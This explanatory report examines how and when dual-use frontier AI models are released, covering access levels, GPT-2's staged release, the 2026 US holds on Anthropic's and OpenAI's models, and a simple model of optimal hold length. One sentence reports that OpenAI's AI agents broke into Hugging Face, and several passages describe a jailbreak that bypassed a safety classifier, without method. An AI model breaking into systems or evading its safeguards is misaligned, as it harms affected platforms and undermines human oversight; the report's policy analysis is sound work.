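# Deciding When to Release Dual-Use Frontier AI Models: Regulators, Capability Levels and Release Windows

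## What counts as releasing a dual-use model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced current models. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, while older programs did one job each. The benchmark moves, as the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. Some of these models can find and exploit software flaws or help with dangerous biology, and governments have begun to ask whether companies alone should decide when to release them.

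Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. The weights determine how the model turns a request into an answer, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most users don't have the file and instead send requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls, which return the answers. Much of what follows depends on the difference between querying a hosted model and having a copy of it.

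A dual-use model has abilities that can be used for both protection and harm. Suppose a hospital's booking website has a bug that lets a stranger read patient records. A model that can find the bug helps both the hospital's engineers, who want to patch it, and a thief, who wants to exploit it, because both must find it first.

Protein design is the everyday example in biology. Many medicines are proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. When Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos 5 model in June 2026, it reported strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 protein targets in one study. Someone with bad intentions could use the same skill on a toxin or a virus. Anthropic also tested whether the model could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. The model did better than specialised protein models,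 although it had not been trained for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is far from designing a pathogen, but Anthropic took it as a warning as well as a success.

Four terms recur in arguments about such models. *Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has. If a search engine or an older model would help as much, the uplift is close to zero, even if the model's answer looks alarming. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability that triggers extra duties or a hold. A *hold* is a period in which a developer keeps a finished model from wider release, by choice or because a government requires it. *Safeguards* are measures against misuse of a released model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, vetting its users, or running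 classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. If its safeguards work, a model far above a threshold can still give the public little uplift, so a company can sell a model whose full abilities it considers dangerous.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the company can use to systems that anyone can download in full. A slightly different division is more useful for the dual-use models of 2026, because vetting and safeguards now matter as much as the technical means of access.

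| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems | All use, though outsiders see little of it | Yes |
| Government testing | Evaluators at public agencies | Use on the company's servers; less if an agency runs its own copy | Yes, if the agency holds no copy or returns it |
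| Trusted partners | Vetted organisations, usually defenders of software or infrastructure | Requests and answers | Yes |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone with an account, minus the blocked topics | Requests, answers and blocked attempts | Yes, at a cost to customers |
| Public access with fewer safeguards | Anyone with an account, with more of the model's abilities | Requests and answers | Yes, by restoring the safeguards |
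| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Nothing, once people run their own copies | No |

A company that deploys a model internally has not yet released it. A rule that covers only release would therefore not apply, even if the company used the model to write code for six months before making it public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that outsiders know little about the systems companies use in-house. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, among the tools still to be developed, infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when an internal deployment crosses a regulatory threshold.

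Government testers get access next, to measure what the model can do and try to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the June launch. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), US developers may voluntarily give the government this access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model.

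The June launch also shows how one model can be at two steps at once. Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers pass most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model; on average, they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers who already had its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to give biomedical researchers access with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones left in place, so the safeguards it lifts depend on the user's field of work. It keeps 30 days of traffic for every customer at every level so that it can detect attacks spread across many requests.

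Vetting does not reliably restrict access to approved users. Solaiman points out that approved users can share a password or a screen, and that those who hold the weights can send the file to others.

The fifth step needs no launch event. Anthropic admitted that it had made Fable 5's safeguards broader than it would like and planned to narrow them. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that by September the successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale with adjusted safety interventions, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. Safeguards can also tighten after launch. When researchers at Amazon found a way round one of Fable 5's blocks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. A regulator who watched only launch dates would miss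 these changes, though they alter what the public can do with the model.

A developer can end a hosted release almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, taking away a product that, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people could use. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

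Withdrawing a model also stops only its future use. Attackers keep the code it has already written, and competitors keep the answers they have collected and can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise says there is "no undo button". The company also loses the power to restrict access, monitor for abuse or roll back a bad version. Users can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and sometimes do so by accident, since even ordinary training data can weaken them. If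 the company releases a repaired version, it protects only those who choose to install it.

The same properties also bring benefits. Defenders can inspect an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, hospitals can keep patient data on the premises, and independent researchers can check a developer's claims. The largest models also need computing power and expertise that few people have, which limits misuse in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access more generally, since a model that is available to everyone may be usable by only a few. Even so, Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability levels that trigger action should be set more cautiously for open weights than for hosted models. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, so it is recommending more caution for its own releases.

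A company can also reach the last step by accident. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. Every "yes" in the table's last column holds only if nobody steals or leaks the weights.

Deciding when to release a model therefore involves several questions, and the answers can differ between cybersecurity and biology even for the same model. A premature hosted release may do irreversible harm, but the developer can withdraw access to avoid adding to it. Developers can't withdraw open weights once they are published, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before an open-weight release than before any other kind.

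### Who sets the date

By default, the developer decides when to release a model. Solaiman observed in 2023 that the organisations building these systems largely determined their release, and that no standards body defined responsible release. Three years later, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that companies still set the terms of access case by case. Developers know their models best, but they also earn money by launching early and lose customers if a rival launches first. Governments have occasionally intervened, as in June 2026, when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory preclearance, meaning a legal requirement that an authority approve a product before its release.

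### The staged release of GPT-2

Developers held models back well before any government asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. The company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

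In May OpenAI recast its refusal as a *staged release*, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. It released a version with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it monitored online forums for signs of misuse and shared the unreleased versions with research groups at four institutions. It wanted to know whether people believed the model's text, whether software could detect that text, what biases the model had and whether anyone was misusing it.

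The evidence was mixed. People surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, well short of the 99.9% or more that the company thought a working system would need. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

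By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November, larger language models were public. OpenAI still completed its staged release of GPT-2 to give later developers a complete test case.

Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), judged the approach worth repeating but found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication. The value of waiting depended on how far other laboratories had got, which the company had struggled to learn. Negotiating access with each partner separately was slow, so the report suggested vetting partners once for several models.

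We can't tell from this record whether the nine months prevented any harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing. Each stage in 2019 also put the weights of a somewhat stronger model online permanently, whereas Anthropic's stages in 2026 opened one hosted model to different groups of people, and the company could still withdraw it. GPT-2's release is a precedent for waiting and watching between stages, but it offers little guidance on how to run a reversible release.

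OpenAI made all of those decisions itself. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should choose who gets early access, partly because testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. The proposal covered only early access, but it raises the wider question of whether a regulator should make any of these decisions instead of the developer. If so, someone has to work out how the timing of each step should depend on what the model can do. The officials would also need to know enough about the model, its safeguards and competing models to judge whether a delay would be useful.

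## How the US government came to control release dates in 2026

At the start of 2026, American AI companies chose when to release their models. The federal government was most closely involved through agreements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had reached with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. But not every frontier developer had signed such an agreement, and the agreements gave the public no view of the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

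By the end of June 2026, the Commerce Department had forced one company to take its two newest models offline, and the White House had persuaded another to postpone a public launch. Neither action was based on a law that Congress had written for AI models.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic itself imposed the first hold on a model release in 2026. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that in April the company shared Claude Mythos Preview with only a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute more widely. The partners joined through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work that had about 200 member firms by early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

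The announcement set off a policy process in Washington. Anthropic says it worked with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies from about late April while they developed their approach. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that political infighting over how strict and how compulsory testing of new models should be then delayed the resulting executive order for weeks. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

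Much of the order concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 covers frontier models, and its text in the Federal Register is narrower than some reporting on it. Three departments (Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense, which the order calls the Department of War) had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for assessing how well AI models carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers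 "as appropriate". Only cyber capability counts, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The framework is voluntary. Developers can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. They can give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" it to "other trusted partners", under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

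The order counts the 30 days back from a covered model's release to trusted partners, which many people misread. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, for example, describes a government review 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, government testers could have it from 1 September at the earliest. The order doesn't set the time between that release and the public one, which could be a day or six months. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still be within the text. Anyone who takes the figure as the wait before a public launch may underestimate how long a covered model takes to reach ordinary users. They would also wrongly assume that section 3 gives the government a say over the public launch date.

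Section 3 ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the authority that existing law gives to any department. It also says that the order gives no one an enforceable right against the government, so a company could not rely on the no-licensing clause alone in court. The Commerce Department already had power over exports, and it used that power ten days later.

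The Congressional Research Service noted other gaps. The order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model, and it provides no new money. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, nearly two months before the new benchmark and framework were due. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

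Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported that the department had used national security export controls. These can require a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the country. The rules call such sharing a "deemed export". The ban formally allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it led to a worldwide shutdown that night because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

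The department gave no specific details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The company later traced the concern to the report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's blocks.

The jailbreak explains the letter's restrictions poorly. A jailbreak works as well for Americans as for anyone else, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already worked without the cybersecurity safeguards and so gained nothing from bypassing them. The department may have had other reasons that it left out of the letter.

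Anthropic replied the same day that it would comply but disagreed. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would, in the company's words, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted that power to come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argued that the directive met none of those tests.

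Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but it supported its case with tests. It ran the task on eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. If that is right, the uplift from the jailbreak was close to zero. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though Anthropic is the only source here for CAISI's view. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model because of a weakness in those safeguards.

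Relations between the company and the administration were already bad. In March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks broke down over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. Wingrove and Metz called the June order the most significant US intervention to date in an AI company's operations.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, and co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* cites reports that around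 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back. That was about half the number in Project Glasswing at the start of the month.

Officials therefore restored the more dangerous model first. The order makes sense if they cared about who could use a model, because they could check a list of 100 American organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented, done by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that exports and deemed exports no longer needed a licence. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security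 risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- Government partners will get early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will also get the accompanying safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work beside them during testing.
- The company will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
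- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so they can't all have been conditions for getting the models back. It had also worked closely with the government to train the new classifier against the Amazon technique. Nobody has published a test result or safeguard standard that the models had to meet before the controls could be lifted.

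Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The government's influence over Mythos 5 continued after the legal controls ended. In its 30 June announcement, after the licence requirement had been removed, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding Mythos 5 access to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

The dispute also produced a proposal for deciding when a jailbreak is serious. Developers have no agreed way to rank such findings, Anthropic argued, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act on them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

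- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

The June jailbreak, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first two criteria. With a scale like this, officials and the company could at least have argued about the same things, though it would not have settled what the Commerce Department should do.

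### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, before Anthropic's models were back, Axios reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The offices cited security concerns, and an unnamed source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that capable. Lutnick had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

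The limited preview opened on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return. Accounts differ on how far officials chose the customers. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, described officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) is milder, stating that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Officials had a veto over who could buy the product if they approved each customer, but not if OpenAI merely reported the names of customers it had chosen.

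OpenAI complied, but Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a public post because the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the process as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, while the administration finished the framework that the executive order required.

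The preview also held back the less capable versions of GPT-5.6. Selected partners got first access to all three versions: Sol, the strongest; Terra, which OpenAI rated as competitive with its existing GPT-5.5 at half the cost; and Luna, the cheapest. GPT-5.5 was already public, so holding back Terra probably kept little new capability from anyone. Even Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety policy. But the company conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and it gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI objected more to the government's role in the process than to starting with a small release.

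The hold ended after further testing by CAISI and meetings between officials and OpenAI, which sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and late that night the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official cited the executive order as barring mandatory licensing, but the relevant clause covers only section 3. All three versions went on general release on 9 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

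Both descriptions have some merit. OpenAI received a request and, as far as anyone has reported, no legal order, so it could in principle have refused. But the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's products off the market two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress regards that action as an implicit threat to every later frontier model and describes the result as a licensing system in all but name. Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. Still, OpenAI meant to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, and it waited until 9 July because the government asked.

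### A finished framework that stayed private

Both companies had asked for a repeatable process. In early July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating one. On 3 August, two days after the deadline in the executive order, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

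The next day, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms went through the document with officials in Washington. Fortune (2026) learned that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the voluntary framework to be secret.

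Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

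Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a later model went through the framework unless the developer or an official says so. For example, Anthropic's decision in September to limit Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners may have come from the company's own policy, a government review, or both.

### The September accord

By autumn, public attention had shifted from how people might use the models to what the models did on their own. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which prompted a new push for safety measures. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

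Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model does what its developers intend) and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They also accepted outside evaluations and an independent board-level committee to review reports on these controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

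Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. One of them is the release date. None of the reported commitments sets a hold, a release threshold or a procedure for ending a dispute like the one in June. The accord also has no reported limit on the Commerce Department's power to send another letter.

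Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex. But CAISI's staff had done a version of this in June and July, and the executive order is written on the assumption that government testers can do it within 30 days.

### The four holds side by side

The government's holds on public access lasted 13 and 19 days, both shorter than the 30 days the order allows for testing before partners receive a model. The table includes Mythos Preview for comparison because Anthropic held it back on its own initiative.

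| Model | Length of hold | Trigger | Stated reason | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April; a safeguarded model of the same class, Fable 5, reached the public on 9 June | Anthropic's own decision | Its ability to find software vulnerabilities made wide distribution too risky | Anthropic's own judgement; it sold Fable 5 only with strong safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 14 days for about 100 US organisations (12 to 26 June); export controls ended on 30 June | Commerce Department letter imposing export controls | National security; officials feared that users could bypass safeguards | "Significant progress" on the risks, in Lutnick's judgement; initial return to approved partners only |
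| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days (12 June to 1 July) | The same letter | The same | Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 13 days between the limited preview and public release (26 June to 9 July) | Request from two White House offices | Security concerns about "Mythos-like" capability | None published; CAISI tests and meetings with officials came first |

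## What a delay buys and when it stops paying

If nothing else changes, delaying a model's release by a month only postpones the same damage by a month. A delay helps when people use it to patch software, strengthen the model's safeguards, prepare other defences or learn something that could change the release decision. These jobs take very different amounts of time, so a delay long enough for one may be much too short for another.

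### What can improve during a hold

In cybersecurity, the most direct benefit of a delay is time to patch. Defenders who get a model before attackers do can use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox after getting access to Mythos Preview, according to *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026). But developers have to write, test and ship each patch, and it protects users only after they install it, which can take months.

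Safeguards can improve faster, because the work happens inside one company. Anthropic trained its classifier against the Amazon technique within the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. The essay also discloses that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

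Press accounts of that essay differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described six extra weeks before a release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a training delay, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) says the company moved the start of training from November to January. The six weeks therefore seem to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. The pause on releases is a hold in the sense used here, and Anthropic tied its end to better classifiers, not to a date.

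Better safeguards on one company's model don't prevent misuse of a rival's model or an open-weight model, so they are most useful while that company is the only source of the capability.

A hold also gives evaluators time to measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack, but they can't learn how the public will misuse a model it doesn't have. Evidence is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. If officials would clear a model on 1 August whatever the tests showed, two more weeks of testing would not help them decide. Evaluators can also start earlier. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture in the company with "employee-like access" to its models, which could allow some testing before a model is finished.

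### Adaptation buffers

Defences that have little to do with the model itself usually take longest to put in place. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues for them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She notes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. A government that fears one ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, therefore can't keep it scarce for long without ever more intrusive controls.

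Toner calls the gap between the frontier model and its widely available equivalents an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these suggestions as a sketch because she isn't a specialist in either field.

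She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping a frontier model private for some months. Or researchers can forecast the capability earlier, so that preparations begin before the model exists. Unlike a delay, forecasting can gain a month without withholding anything from users, if the forecast is good enough for people to act on.

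Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Neither they nor Toner promise that adaptation will be enough. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or that infrastructure operators might be unable to change their practices in time.

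### An illustrative model of the best hold

A small model shows how patching, rivals and lost benefits together determine how long a hold should last. It is illustrative and uses round numbers, not measurements. It assumes the following:

- A new AI model can find a fixed stock of flaws in the world's software. Defenders have it from day 0, with or without a hold, and the number of unpatched flaws falls by half every 60 days.
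- Attackers gain the capability when the hold ends, on day h, or when a rival or open-weight model catches up, on day L, whichever comes first.
- If attackers had the capability on day 0, they would do harm worth a per day. The harm shrinks in proportion to the share of flaws still unpatched.
- Each day of the hold costs c in benefits that the wider public goes without.

On day t, the unpatched share is 2^(−t/60). That is 71% after 30 days, 35% after 90 and 12.5% after 180.

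Now consider whether to extend the hold by one day. The extra day prevents harm worth a × 2^(−t/60) and costs c. Early on, the harm prevented may be much larger than the cost, but it shrinks as defenders patch. The hold should end when the two are equal, at a × 2^(−h/60) = c. Solving for h gives the best hold:

h* = 60 × log₂(a/c), but never more than L

Suppose a day of attacks at the start would do four times as much harm as a day of delay, so that a/c = 4. The best hold is then 60 × log₂(4) = 120 days. By then a quarter of the flaws remain, and a day of attacks does as much harm as a day of delay. Each doubling of a/c adds 60 days to the best hold. If a is no larger than c, there should be no hold.

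If a rival catches up after 90 days, the best delay falls to 90 days. Attackers have the capability from then on whatever the regulator does, so each further day of delay adds a loss of c without preventing any harm.

The table totals the lost benefits and harm for a/c = 4, counting one day of lost benefits as 1. Daily harm shrinks after release and adds up to about 87 times the harm on release day (60 divided by the natural logarithm of 2).

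| Length of hold | Share unpatched at the end | Harm after release | Lost benefits | Total with no rival | Total if a rival arrives on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100% | 346 | 0 | 346 | 346 |
| 30 days | 71% | 245 | 30 | 275 | 275 |
| 90 days | 35% | 122 | 90 | 212 | 212 |
| 120 days | 25% | 87 | 120 | 207 | 242 |
| 180 days | 12.5% | 43 | 180 | 223 | 302 |

The first month of delay does the most good, and extra days add little near the best length. With no rival, stopping at 90 days instead of 120 loses only about 5 units, but holding for 120 days when a rival arrives on day 90 wastes 30 units. In this example, a regulator who is unsure when others will catch up loses less by stopping early than by stopping late.

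At this rate of patching, defenders would have closed about 14% of the flaws in the 13 days that GPT-5.6 was held back, and 20% in the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. For the first two weeks of the June order, the government also cut off access for defenders who had been using Mythos 5. If the holds did any good, it was probably mostly because of the new classifier and the extra testing.

Safeguards lower a in the model. If 42 days of work on classifiers cut a from 4 to 1, releasing on day 42 would mean 42 in lost benefits and about 53 in later harm. The total of 95 is less than half the best figure in the table. A rival that arrived on day 90 without such safeguards would raise the total to 187, which is still below 212 but eliminates most of the gain.

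### Relaxing the assumptions

**The speed of patching.** Verizon's annual study of data breaches offers a rough check on the example's assumption that half of all flaws disappear every 60 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43, and that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to exploit. If half of all flaws disappeared every 43 days instead, the best hold in the example would shrink from 120 days to 86. But the study measures how long it takes to patch flaws that are already public, whereas someone must first find the flaws a new model could discover and write fixes for them. The low share of fixed flaws also suggests that many last far longer than the median, and a hold of a few months would not cover those.

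Finding more flaws can also slow repairs. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, drew on more than a billion repair records and compared patching to a treadmill that is speeding up. Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaws being reported so much faster than they can be fixed that some programmes that pay for the reports have closed. If defenders can fix only a limited number of flaws a week, a model that is better at finding them won't help halve the backlog every 60 days.

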